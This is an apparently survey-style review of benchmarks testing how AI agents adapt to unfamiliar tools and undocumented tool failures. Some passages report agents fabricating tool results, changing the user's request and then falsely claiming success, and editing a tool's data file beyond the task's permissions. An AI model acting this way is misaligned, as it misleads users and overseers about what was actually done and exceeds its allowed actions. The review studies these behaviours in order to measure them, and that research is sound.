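In the paper's subtitle, "Agents Search Exhaustively Even When Their Own Map Points to the Next Step", the map is what the agent has learned about which name belongs to which function. After drift, an agent could use it to find a missing function without searching. The example below shows how, using three functions instead of seven.

| Name | Before drift | After drift |
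|---|---|---|
| `fn_a` | reads a file | tests a connection |
| `fn_b` | lists programs | reads a file |
| `fn_c` | tests a connection | lists programs |

An agent that wants to read a file calls `fn_a`, but the function names have been reassigned and `fn_a` now tests a connection. Testing a connection used to be `fn_c`, so the agent tries `fn_c` and gets a list of programs. Listing programs used to be `fn_b`, so it tries `fn_b`, which reads the file. In this method, which Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing, the agent uses each wrong result to choose the next name to try. The chain always ends at the function it wants because every name has exactly one function.

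With seven functions in the chain, tracing the cycle takes six extra calls, while trying other names at random takes about 14. There is a 71% chance that at least one of the four functions needed for a task has moved, so an agent with a complete and current map would average 4.25 extra calls per task.

After the first task, Claude Sonnet 5 took 36.9 actions per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 28.7. Toh and colleagues subtract the five actions that every task requires and compare the remainder with the 4.25 actions that cycle tracing would need. Sonnet's remainder was 7.5 times that number, and Gemini's was 5.6 times.

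This comparison overstates the effect of drift. Even when the names stayed the same, Sonnet needed 16.4 actions per task and Gemini 9.8, partly because they were still discovering functions. Using those figures as the baseline instead of five leaves about 21 extra actions for Sonnet and 19 for Gemini, which is still more than four times the number needed for cycle tracing.

The 4.25 figure also applies only to an agent with a complete map, which neither model had when drift began. By the end of the first task, they had successfully called only 21 or 22 of the 28 functions on average. An agent looking for one of 21 functions it knew, after that function had moved, would have about a 13% chance of knowing the other six in the chain, so it could start cycle tracing but would usually get stuck.

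Toh and colleagues' other measurement largely avoids this problem because it covers one step at a time. Whenever a model had seen that a name had changed, they checked whether it called the next name in the chain within three actions. Gemini did so in 11.0% of 484 cases, compared with 10.8% for picking at random among the names it had already identified. Sonnet did so in 14.1% of 604 cases, compared with 10.6% for random picking, a small difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). Even with the written memory, Gemini followed the chain 12.8% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

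Sonnet followed the chain just as rarely at a high reasoning setting as at a low one. However, it completed every episode with drift at the high setting, up from 60% at the low setting. It repeated itself less while searching, so it ran out of actions less often.

This is good evidence that the two models don't use cycle tracing, but weaker evidence that they couldn't. They had little reason to look for a shortcut, because Sonnet solved every task within its 100 actions by ordinary searching. The trick also isn't obvious, since it solves a well-known and reputedly difficult puzzle about 100 prisoners looking for their numbers in 100 boxes. Toh and colleagues argue that an agent could at least notice the pattern over several tasks. A limit of, say, 20 actions per task after the first would show whether agents find the shortcut when they need it.

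### Agents that write their own manual

A written memory is only as good as the conclusions in it. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, studied whether a model can write useful documentation from experience. They used three kinds of tasks:

- Function calling: 150 simple requests, such as getting the weather or calculating the area of a polygon, with two to four functions each. The functions are existing ones with new names such as `function_1`. The agent gets these names alone, the names with a description, or the names with a list of parameters.
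- Chess: the agent can't choose a move itself. It has to pick one of several tools, which then picks the move. In one set, each of four tools plays well in one phase of the game and at random in the others. In another set, three tools play at different strengths. Hallinan and colleagues invented the tools, but used Stockfish, a real chess program, to choose the good moves.
- Search: the agent answers difficult questions with nine search tools, each of which covers a different part of a fixed collection of documents. In some runs it also has a tenth tool that covers everything. These tools are invented too, although the documents are real.

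Hallinan and colleagues' method, ToolObserver, uses two models. An agent attempts a task, and an editor reads the record of its calls and results and rewrites the tools' descriptions. The agent then tries again with the new descriptions. In function calling, they get up to ten rounds on the same request, without access to the correct answer. In chess and search, they work on separate training examples, and the editor receives either the correct answers or a score for the board position. These agents therefore get more help than one that has to learn a tool by itself.

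ToolObserver worked best in function calling. When GPT-5 started with only meaningless names, it reached 80%, compared with 44% for Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately before the task. When agents had descriptions but no parameter names, they initially solved nothing because they kept calling the functions without arguments. Error messages and results raised the score to 86%, while full documentation gave 95%.

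In chess, the results were much worse. Without documentation, GPT-5 picked the right specialist for the phase of the game 23.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four tools. Rewritten descriptions raised this to 40.1%, and the true descriptions raised it to 64.4%. With the three tools of different strengths, GPT-5 picked the strongest 24.9% of the time without documentation and 29.1% with rewritten descriptions, both below the 33% expected from guessing. With the true descriptions, GPT-5 picked the strongest tool 100% of the time.

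Hallinan and colleagues point out that a weaker tool may be good enough to beat a weak opponent. GPT-5's playing strength did improve, from 1572 to 1756 on the Elo scale used in chess. But the descriptions were poor, and an agent that relied on them would choose tools for the wrong reasons. ToolObserver recommended the opening specialist for simplified positions, "especially endgames", where that tool plays random moves. It also described the weakest of the three engines as good at spotting immediate tactical chances and the strongest as a solid defender.

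In chess, it is hard to tell which call led to a good position. The position may result from an earlier move or the opponent's mistake, and the editor can easily find a pattern in such noise. A function that calculates an area gives much clearer feedback because it returns either the right kind of number or an error.

Search produced mixed results. With nine tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% it reached with the true descriptions, and the agent made 6.3 calls per question instead of 10. With the tenth tool added, accuracy rose only from 21.8% to 22.1%, a gain of about two questions out of 747 that could easily be luck. The true descriptions scored 27.8%, so search closed a twentieth of the gap, which Hallinan and colleagues describe as a significant portion.

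Learning from experience also takes time and money. In function calling with meaningless names, GPT-5 needed an average of 3.4 rounds of rewriting before the descriptions stopped changing. ToolObserver still used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens than Play2Prompt. Play2Prompt used up to about 1.7 million tokens, largely because it tested many functions that no task needed. A cheaper editor saves more money but can write worse notes. On a harder subset of the function-calling tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 62% with GPT-5 as its editor and 54% when it did the editing itself.

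### Learning from recorded calls

An agent can avoid some of this trial and error if it has records of the tool in use. Bhrij Patel (not the Patel of the VisProg study), Jagmohan and Vempaty replaced documentation with such records in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (2025). Each record, called a demonstration, consists of a task, the steps so far and the next function call, taken from a successful run by an agent that had the original documentation.

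The functions come from three public collections of tasks that imitate office software, an online shop and a customer-relations system. They keep their original names and are of familiar kinds, and a model can infer most of what it needs from names such as `email.reply_email`. The agents mainly lacked details, such as what each argument should contain.

The agents were o3-mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all from OpenAI. Two open models wrote documentation but did not act as agents. The table shows o3-mini's success rates with five demonstrations per function.

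| In the prompt | Office (WorkBench) | Shop (τ-Bench) | Customer relations (CRMArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 41.5% | 48.5% | 69.2% |
| A manual that the model wrote from them | 28.9% | 10.4% | 52.3% |
| The same manual with the example calls | 32.6% | 41.0% | 60.5% |
| Original documentation | 24.2% | 78.6% | 72.1% |

All three models succeeded more often in all three collections when the model-written manual also included explicit calls. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 8.2% to 54.1% in customer relations. The manuals often omitted or misdescribed details that were clear from the calls. For example, some included an instruction to put a time zone in a date, which caused an error.

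The demonstrations may also have brought back the leaks that removing the documentation was supposed to eliminate. In the office tasks, o3-mini did better with demonstrations than with the original documentation. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because the training and test tasks are similar, since each collection repeats the same kinds of request. An agent that sees a recorded reply to one email can answer another by changing only the address and the text.

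Patel and colleagues then had o3-mini practise on the training tasks and critique each call it had made, checking whether the call repeated an earlier one, had the right arguments and came at the right point. The model turned these critiques into guidelines and added them to its manual. In the office tasks, the success rate rose from 30.1% with the manual alone to as much as 42.5%. The rate with the original demonstrations and no practice was 44.1%, so the guidelines recovered most of the performance lost by using the manual instead. For example, when asked to delete a customer called Kerry Moore, the agent with the plain manual entered her name where the function required an identification number. The guidelines included a warning against this and an instruction to look up the number first.

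The critiques didn't help in the shop tasks. Many of the shop's functions need an order number that starts with "#", and an agent that leaves it out gets the message "Order not found", which doesn't suggest a formatting mistake. Some critiques marked correct calls as wrong, and in two runs the guidelines included an instruction to remove the "#". When Patel and colleagues added the correct rule by hand, the success rate rose from 10% to 49%. The example calls include the "#", which may be why the manual worked so much better with them.

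All three agents are now old, and their short context windows limited the experiment. Most scored zero on the shop and customer-relations tasks with 15 or more demonstrations per function because the prompt no longer fit. Newer models accept much longer prompts, but error messages could mislead them too.

### Training models to try tools first

A model can also learn the habit of exploring. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to try out tools before starting a task. Their method, ToolMaster, first trains the small model to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which makes trial calls, observes the results and then uses the tools to solve the task. The small model then practises on 800 further tasks, with rewards for following the required format and answering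 correctly.

Qwen2.5-7B improved from 43.4% to 66.4% on StableToolBench, a collection similar to the training tasks. The best of the other training methods brought the same model to 58.4%. Much of the improvement came from training in general rather than from trial calls. When Gao and colleagues repeated the first stage without trial calls, the model scored 55.4% after that stage instead of 59.7%.

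The gains carried over to two other collections. On ToolHop, which requires several tools in sequence, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 16.7% to 37.4%. The newer Qwen3-8B started much higher and gained less, rising from 38.6% to 45.0%. Gao and colleagues also measured how similar the documentation of ToolHop's tools was to that of the training tools. ToolMaster's advantage over a version trained without trial calls was larger on questions that involved unfamiliar tools.

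The "unfamiliar" tools in ToolMaster's tests are unlike those in its training tasks, but they still have documentation and meaningful names. ToolMaster therefore shows only that trial calls help an agent that already has documentation. Nobody has yet reported how it performs on functions with meaningless names like `fn_3d8a`.

Trial calls also slow the agent down, since it has to wait for every result. More seriously, they can change things. The unlabelled functions in ScrambleToolBench only look up information, so an agent can safely call all 28. Gao and colleagues warn that an agent exploring real tools might modify data, and recommend safeguards or a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Without such protection, an agent could delete someone's record while finding out what an unlabelled function does.

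## What do agents do when an invented tool fails in a way its documentation does not mention?

When a tool returns an error message, agents often recover if calling it again or using another tool works. When a tool returns a wrong result without an error message, they usually carry on as though it were right. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when every tool worked, 49% when a tool returned a temporary error, and about 6% when a tool silently returned corrupted data. With a warning in the prompt that tools might fail, it completed 76% of the tasks with temporary errors and just over a quarter of those with corrupted data.

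Most of the tools in such tests imitate familiar ones, and they mostly fail in familiar ways. The results therefore show much more about how agents handle ordinary faults than about how they would handle faults unlike any in their training.

### Kinds of undocumented failure

An undocumented failure is an error, limit or wrong result that a tool's documentation doesn't mention. An error message alone doesn't prove that a tool has failed. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives rules for reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did and what its tools returned. Under these rules, a search that reports "no results" has worked, and so has a command that reports "file not found". Likewise, Tholl, the fictional ring of records, would be working if `lift` returned an error for an empty ring.

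Undocumented failures differ in how long they last, whether they produce an error message, and whether the tool worked normally beforehand. Suppose a ring holds A, B, C and D, with A on top. An agent lifts A, which leaves B on top, and then calls `turn 2` to bring up D. The table shows five ways Tholl could depart from its manual.

| Fault | What happens | What would reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
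| Temporary, with an error | The first `turn` after a lift returns "ring warm" and does nothing. The next one works. | The error comes back after another lift, but not when the agent turns the ring twice in a row. |
| Permanent, with an error | After the first lift, every `turn` returns "ring warm". | On a new ring, `turn` works until the agent lifts something. |
| Temporary, silent | The first `turn` after a lift moves one place too few, so C comes up instead of D. | The record isn't the one the agent expected, but a second `turn` in a row moves the right distance. |
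| Permanent, silent | After the first lift, every `turn` moves one place too few. | Two turns in a row both fall short. |
| Late change | Tholl follows its manual for 20 calls, and then one of the other faults begins. | A call that worked earlier gives a different result on an identical ring. |

An agent that repeats its call gets past the temporary error without learning anything about the cause. If the fault is silent, repeating the call doesn't help. The first `turn 2` stops one place short and brings up C, and the second moves the full two places and brings up B. An agent that understood the fault could call `turn 3` instead, or call `turn 1` first to use up the missing step.

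Silent faults are also hard to notice. An agent sees a record only when it lifts that record, so it has to know the order of the ring to realise that C is wrong. Checking the ring takes more lifts, and each one triggers the fault again.

A tool that changes late in a test poses the opposite difficulty, because the agent has good evidence for a belief that is no longer true. In ScrambleToolBench, for example, functions exchange names partway through.

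### Seven responses in a transcript

An agent that meets one of these faults can respond in at least seven ways:

- **Repeating the call.** It calls `turn 2` again with the same arguments.
- **Varying the call to diagnose the fault.** It tries `turn 1`, or tries `turn 2` on a ring from which it has lifted nothing. The call may bring it no closer to D, but the result will differ depending on the cause.
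- **Using another tool.** It lifts B and C out of the way to reach D.
- **Doing the work by hand.** It knows that the ring held A, B, C and D, so it works out the answer without Tholl.
- **Inventing a result.** It names a record that no call returned and that it had no way of working out.
- **Exceeding the task's permissions.** It edits the file in which Tholl stores the ring, although the task allowed only the three commands.
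- **Reporting the failure.** It tells the user that `turn` stopped working after a lift and that it couldn't fetch the record.

When an agent answers "D", the answer alone often doesn't show whether the agent fetched it, worked it out or guessed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly criticizes common tests of tool use for giving an invented wrong answer the same score as an honest report of failure, though a user would much prefer the honest report.

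Some invented tool results look real. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) describes runs in which a small model, glm-4-9b, never made a valid call but sometimes wrote answers that began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. Only the absence of a call in the transcript showed that these results were invented. An agent may also get the right answer by breaking a rule, so rule violations need their own score. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports policy violations separately from success.

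### Hell or High Water: finding another route

*Hell or High Water* (August 2025) tests whether an agent can find another way to an answer after a function fails. Wang and colleagues gave the functions and their arguments meaningless names, such as `function_987` and `lambda_epsilon`. A language model wrote each function's documentation from its code.

One question is about employees who report to a manager called Payam. An agent can call `function_987`, which takes a manager's first name and returns the employees' numbers and salaries. It can also use `function_985` to look up Payam's number and pass that to `function_986`, which finds the people who report to him. The test disables `function_987` if the agent starts with it, leaving the two-step route open. If the agent starts with `function_985` instead, `function_987` still works.

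In the main experiment, the agent has to find its functions with a search tool that returns their names and short descriptions. It can then ask for the full documentation of any function, write Python code that calls it, and read the output. The table shows the share of the 830 questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | All functions work | First function fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
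| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Every model's score fell by more than a third. The models are now old, and Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost, so the figures are weak evidence of what agents can do today.

Much of the difficulty lies in finding another route among many functions. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues put the three necessary functions in the prompt. When these were the only functions there, Qwen 2.5 did almost as well after a failure as without one. Its score after a failure fell below 40% when about 80 irrelevant functions were added, close to its result with the search tool.

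Gemini's mistakes in the main experiment support the same conclusion. In 57.1% of its 489 failures, a function it needed never appeared in its search results. In another 25.5%, the function appeared but Gemini didn't use it. Calling functions in the wrong order, or finding only one of the two functions, accounted for 12.3%. Longer detours weren't consistently harder either. Gemini succeeded on 38.3% of questions when its remaining route took one call and on 43.2% when it took several.

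These figures don't isolate the effect of the failure. Gemini got 237 questions wrong even when every function worked, so nearly half of its 489 failures may have had nothing to do with the disabled function. Disabling a function also removes one of the routes to the answer, as well as presenting the agent with an obstacle. A better baseline would leave that function out of the library from the beginning. If agents scored just as badly then, their trouble would be finding the remaining route, not reacting to the failure.

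Unclear questions also caused some of the errors. When Wang and colleagues added clarifying details, such as whether a question concerned national or regional elections, Qwen's score after a failure rose from 35.3% to 47.7%, but Llama 3.3's fell from 38.9% to 36.5%.

The functions are new and have meaningless names, but they look things up in ordinary databases of employees, films and students, and their documentation describes in plain English what each one does. The manual doesn't mention the failure, but the error message reports that the function is currently unavailable and adds, "Please try a different function." An agent that follows this advice doesn't need to work out what went wrong.

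### ToolMaze: errors and silent faults

ToolMaze, a test by Zhu and colleagues, separates temporary faults from permanent ones and announced faults from silent ones. Its 270 simulated tools are modelled on real APIs, with names such as `get_weather` and `book_flight`. Their names and purposes are familiar to a language model, but the agent can't know in advance which tool will fail or how.

The 400 tasks come in four types. Some consist of a fixed chain of five to seven steps with no alternatives. In others, one step has an equivalent tool or an equivalent series of tools. The longest tasks combine several such choices. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults:

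- A temporary error, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", which affects only the first call.
- A permanent error, such as "Tool Permanently Removed".
- A temporary silent fault, in which the first call returns corrupted data.
- A permanent silent fault, in which every call to the tool returns corrupted data.

If several tools can do the same job, the fault affects only the one the agent calls first. A model wrote the corrupted data and was instructed to make it detectable by common sense. For example, a shop's data might show a negative price or minus five items in stock. A request for the weather in Beijing might return the weather in Tokyo, and a confirmed booking might have no booking number.

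Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned about faults. The warning was that tools might return unexpected data, that agents should check whether results made sense, and that other tools might do the same job. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed with the ordinary prompt (before each arrow) and with the warning (after it).

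| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary silent fault | Permanent silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3 | 42.5 → 48.5 | 15.5 → 27.8 | 4.8 → 11.3 | 4.8 → 8.3 |

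The warning had its largest effect on how the stronger models handled silent faults. When warned, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more than six times as many of the tasks with a temporary silent fault. It could evidently spot many of the corrupted results but didn't do so unprompted. MiniMax-M2.7 did no better on the same faults when warned, so it either couldn't recognise them or couldn't work out how to respond.

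The ordinary prompt may be partly to blame. Its instructions were to complete every part of the task and never to substitute the agent's own knowledge for a tool's result. An agent that saw a negative price could call the tool again, but the second instruction discouraged it from overruling the result. The warning prompt kept both instructions and added permission to stop.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from a fault, whether or not they then finished the task. With the warning, the recovery rate across the nine models averaged 81% for temporary errors and 38% for permanent ones. For silent faults, it averaged about 28% for temporary ones and 18% for permanent ones. A retry is enough to recover from any temporary fault, so the gap between 81% and 28% is mainly because agents facing silent faults had no error message to prompt a retry.

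Agents handled permanent errors best when they could swap in a single equivalent tool instead of rebuilding part of their plan. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55% of these tasks, compared with 23% when the workaround required a different series of tools. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 68% and 38%.

Larger models don't seem much better at recovering from these failures. Across six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in task completion, but only 4.9 points in recovery. The six models come from four developers and differ in much besides size, so the exact ratio means little. Wang and colleagues, who compared different sizes of the same models, also found that larger ones answered more questions, but their scores fell about as much when a function failed.

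### Trusting a tool too much or too little

An agent that checks whether a result is plausible can also reject a correct one. Soni's ToolFailBench tests for this error. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property, and 750 of them require a tool. The tools are simple stand-ins for familiar services such as share-price lookups. They work correctly but return values that differ from what a model is likely to remember or guess, and the right response is to use those values anyway.

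Nineteen models called the tool and used its result properly 75% of the time on average. The best, xAI's Grok 4.3, did so 86.3% of the time. Models failed mostly by never calling the tool. Grok 4.3 skipped it in 11.8% of tasks and ignored its result in 1.7%. Apart from two old Llama models, no model ignored the result in more than 5.5% of tasks or added invented details in more than 2.5%. These low rates don't show what the models would do after a tool failure, because each task has a single exchange with the user and no broken tools.

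ToolFailBench and ToolMaze reward opposite responses to a surprising result, because ToolMaze's corrupted data are supposed to be impossible, while ToolFailBench's values are only unexpected. A model that believed every tool result would do very well on ToolFailBench but miss every silent fault in ToolMaze. It isn't always clear whether a value is impossible or just unexpected. ToolMaze's instructions give a temperature of −50°C in a city as an example of an impossible value, but winters in Yakutsk do get that cold.

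Common sense helps even less with an invented tool. It tells an agent that a shop can't have minus five items, but an agent can't tell from record C alone that Tholl should have returned D. The wrong three-digit numbers in FuncBenchGen are just as hard to spot. To catch such a fault, an agent has to predict the result from the tool's rules or check it against another call. ToolMaze therefore probably makes silent faults easier to detect than they would be in a truly unfamiliar tool.

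*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min, Chang and Bisk, 2024), an early study of silent faults, included a faulty object detector of the kind a robot might use. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, models frequently noticed the errors but often failed to recover, and the mistakes then spread to later steps. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but its distinction between noticing a fault and recovering from it is still useful, because a low score on ToolMaze could come from a weakness in either.

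### ToolBench-X: finding out what went wrong

In June, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolBench-X in *Beyond Function Calling* to try to separate diagnosing faults from recovering from them. It contains 1,106 tasks on everyday subjects such as refunds, household budgets and medication reminders. A language model wrote its 4,956 tools and then added a fault to each task, and people checked that each task could still be solved. The tools are new programs with descriptive names and familiar purposes.

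Tian and colleagues divide the faults into five types, which they call hazards. The last column gives the average score of the twelve models they tested, calculated from their results.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value comes back in an unexpected form, perhaps with a unit attached or inside another field. | 58.1% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation. A field may have a new name, or a value a new unit. | 42.3% |
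| Execution failure | The call reaches the tool, which then times out or crashes. | 32.6% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory information. | 31.9% |
| Invocation error | The agent makes a correct call, but something between agent and tool drops or changes an argument. | 26.0% |

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest overall score, 51.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.0%. Each hazard appears only in tasks that suit it, so some of the differences between hazards may come from the tasks.

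In these invocation errors, the tool returns an error about a missing argument even though the agent supplied it and something else lost it. An agent will normally assume that it forgot the argument, and has to compare the error with its own earlier call to see that it didn't.

Specification drift most resembles the silent fault in Tholl, since a value in the wrong unit looks like any other number. But the mismatch is between the tool and its manual, so specification drift doesn't necessarily test whether an agent notices that a tool has changed since an earlier call. ScrambleToolBench is a better test of that.

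After the first error, agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. High retry rates occurred in both strong and weak models, and Tian and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the response suits the fault.

However, the retry rates are weak evidence of the models' own habits, because the prompt included the instruction "If a tool fails, retry it or use another available tool." It also limited agents without hints to one retry per failed tool. Agents had ten rounds per task, with one action in each, and most tasks involved four tools. This left few rounds for diagnostic calls, which the prompt did not encourage.

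Tian and colleagues then took 200 of the tasks and gave five models help whenever they failed. The help was either a hint that described the fault or ten more rounds without a hint.

- Hints raised the models' scores by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points.
- Extra rounds raised them by 3.5 to 11.5 points.
- GPT-5.4 mini reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra rounds.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% with hints and 53.5% with extra rounds.

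With a hint, the models recovered between 60% and 80% of the performance they had lost to the faults. Tian and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is diagnosis, because an agent that knows what is wrong can usually deal with it.

That is the most natural reading, but the comparison is imperfect. The prompts mention hints that require an agent to convert a value or supply a particular field, so some hints probably described part of the remedy as well as the fault. Only the agents without hints were limited to one retry, so those with hints may have had more freedom to experiment. Both groups also learned that their first attempt had failed, whereas an agent that had just accepted a silent error outside a test would not.

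### Reporting failure

In ToolMaze's fixed chains, a permanent error makes the task impossible, and an agent succeeds by stopping and explaining why. The nine models did this in only 1% to 9% of tasks with the ordinary prompt, which told them to complete every step. That instruction probably kept the figures low, but many real users write similar prompts. With the warning, which described when to stop, Qwen3.6-27B's rate rose from 1% to 27%.

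Wang and colleagues also gave agents some questions with only irrelevant functions to choose from. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept going until it ran out of turns. Persistence helps only when an answer exists, and an agent often can't tell whether one does.

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes a worse outcome. It introduces WildAGTEval, a set of 86 simulated functions for a household assistant of the Alexa kind and other common services. The functions are new implementations of familiar ones, and their instructions take up about 34,000 tokens. Two of the test's eight complications are errors while a function runs:

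- A limit that implies a way round it. A request for messages fails, and the error says that only recent ones are available. The agent should ask for recent messages.
- A system failure with a cryptic code, such as `DB_EXHAUSTED_0x7F3A`. The agent should report the error.

*Beyond Perfect APIs* reports that when agents met a problem they couldn't solve, they occasionally kept trying, changed what the user had asked for, and then claimed success. This combines two of the seven responses, because the agent uses another tool and then misreports what it achieved. A test that checked only whether the last call had worked could count this as a success.

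The single complication that hurt performance most was irrelevant material returned along with the right result, such as a sponsored share price for Apple next to the requested one for Amazon. Although this was not an error, it lowered the scores of strong models by 27.3% on average. When several complications accumulated, performance fell by as much as 63.2%.

### Does an invented tool rule out a fallback script?

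An agent can use a fallback script with an invented tool, retrying after any error or switching to another tool. In the tests above, this would often be enough. A retry fixes every temporary fault in ToolMaze, and another tool fixes many of the permanent ones. Hell or High Water has the most unfamiliar tools of these tests, but its error message includes advice to use the appropriate script. Tian and colleagues put two scripts in the prompt. Success under these conditions doesn't show that an agent understood the fault.

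Failures are somewhat more informative, because an agent that could have recovered just by calling the tool again, and didn't, either missed the fault or misjudged it. The low scores on silent faults suggest that the scripts depend heavily on an error message. The scores may be weak evidence of how well the same models would reason about a fault after noticing it, as Gemini's improvement with the warning shows.

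If a test is meant to show that an agent can work out what is wrong with an unfamiliar tool, the agent must not be able to pass it just by retrying, even though retrying is a sensible habit for agents and engineers alike.

### A fault that stock responses cannot fix

A researcher could build such a test with Tholl. The ring holds 50 records whose contents the agent doesn't know, and the task is to report the first and twenty-first. According to the manual, the agent should lift the first record, call `turn 19` and lift again. But `turn 19` returns "ring warm".

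The fault has two versions, with the same manual, task and error message. In one, the ring won't turn after a lift until the agent seats a record, so the agent can put the first record back and call `turn 20`. In the other, the ring turns at most five places at a time after a lift, so the agent can call `turn 5` three times and then `turn 4`.

A limit of 12 calls would stop the agent from extracting the records one at a time, which would take 21 calls. Sigdel and Baral set similar limits on steps, calls and retries.

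| Response | Ring needs a seated record | Ring allows only short turns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat `turn 19` | Fails | Fails |
| Lift out the records one at a time | Runs out of calls | Runs out of calls |
| Seat the first record and call `turn 20` | Works | Fails |
| Turn the ring in short steps | Fails | Works |

An agent that always responds the same way could pass at most one version. To pass both, it would have to try different calls and use the results to choose what to do next. For example, calling `turn 1` would show which version it was in, because the call works only in the version that allows short turns.

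An agent could still find the right call by trying everything in turn, without understanding the fault. A second task with a new ring and the same fault would help to detect this. It could require two other records about as far apart and allow only six calls. An agent that had found the cause would use the working method almost at once, while one that had been lucky might start guessing again.

The researcher would need two comparison groups. One would use a working Tholl, to show whether agents could manage the task without a fault. The other would use the faulty Tholl with a manual that explained the fault, to show whether agents could carry out the remedy once they knew the cause. If they could, failures without the explanation would suggest that agents had trouble diagnosing the fault. Tian and colleagues made the same comparison with hints, but here the manual would give the complete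 explanation from the start and all agents would have the same limit on calls.

The tool could also fail silently, for example if the next `turn` after a lift moved one place too few without an error. The task would then need to include a clue, such as that the tenth record is "Oslo", because otherwise even a perfect agent would have no reason to suspect that its answer was wrong. An agent that checked the tenth record and found something else could work out how far the ring had moved.

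## Does success show that a model can adapt to a new tool?

A model that passes a test with an invented tool has used something it could not have remembered. It is harder to tell whether the model has adapted, because it may have taken the answer from the documentation or from what it knew about older tools that work the same way. There is good evidence that the best agents can chain documented functions, but much less evidence that they can learn a tool whose rules are really new.

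### Five ways to pass

The table shows five ways of passing a test with Tholl, the fictional ring of records.

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Copies an example | The manual shows how to fetch the second record, and the task is to fetch the second record. |
| Fills in a template | The task is to fetch the third record, so the model changes `turn 1` to `turn 2`. |
| Maps the tool onto a known one | The model solves the task with a Python `deque` and translates the commands. |
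| Combines documented functions in a new way | The model moves C between A and B, although the manual has no example of moving a record. |
| Finds a use nobody described | The model counts the records, although Tholl has no command for counting. |

To count the records, the model can use `seat` to place a marker, X, on top of the ring. It then turns the ring one place at a time, lifting each record to read it and putting it back, until X returns. If the ring holds A, B, C and D, the model will see four records before it sees X again. The manual presents `seat` only as a way to add a record, not to mark a place.

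Only the new combination and the undescribed use clearly go beyond the supplied text. Mapping also requires knowledge that isn't in the manual, but the model has it from training. The boundaries are blurred, since a model could move C by translating each step into `deque` commands. Programmers have also long used markers to find the end of a list, so even counting with X may not be new.

An agent could solve Chen and colleagues' tasks by copying answers from the documentation, and it can pass ScrambleToolBench by recognising ordinary functions under meaningless names. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to an undescribed use in the tests so far when it wrote a Python script that generated Brainfuck. Nobody suggested this, but compilers do much the same thing, and the training data surely contains a lot about compilers.

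### The case that this is adaptation

A model cannot have memorized an interface that didn't exist before the test. GPT-5 solved most of the shortest tasks in FuncBenchGen, so it must have used the descriptions to choose which of the randomly named functions to call.

A model can adapt to new functions by analogy with ones it already knows, as people do, although a sceptic may object that this doesn't count as adaptation. A programmer can pick up a new library in an afternoon because it has functions, arguments and return values like those in other libraries she has used. If analogy didn't count, hardly anyone would ever have adapted to a tool. Using an analogy well also takes some skill, because the learner has to choose the right comparison and notice where it breaks down.

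This is a good argument, but many tests include no tasks on which the new tool behaves differently from the familiar one it resembles. A model that treats Tholl as a `deque` will pass every task on which the two behave alike, whether or not it would notice a difference.

### The case that it is old knowledge under new names

Models' mistakes suggest that they often treat a new tool like one they already know. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had documentation for exactly the functions it needed from ndonnx, a recent Python library for working with arrays of numbers. The model measured an array with `len(x)`, which works on an ordinary Python list but not on an ndonnx array. It also called `ndx.average`, but ndonnx has no `average` function like the one in NumPy, the best-known library of this kind.

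If ndonnx had worked like NumPy here, the same guess would have been right and would have looked like learning. Some correct answers are probably guesses of this kind.

Models can also solve many tasks without reading the documentation. Li and colleagues tested models on 187 tasks using numba-cuda, a recent library for programming graphics processors in Python. Qwen3-32B solved 52.94% without documentation and 53.48% with the exact documentation. The tasks contained strong hints, and larger models could solve some tasks from general knowledge of CUDA, Nvidia's widely used system for programming its graphics processors.

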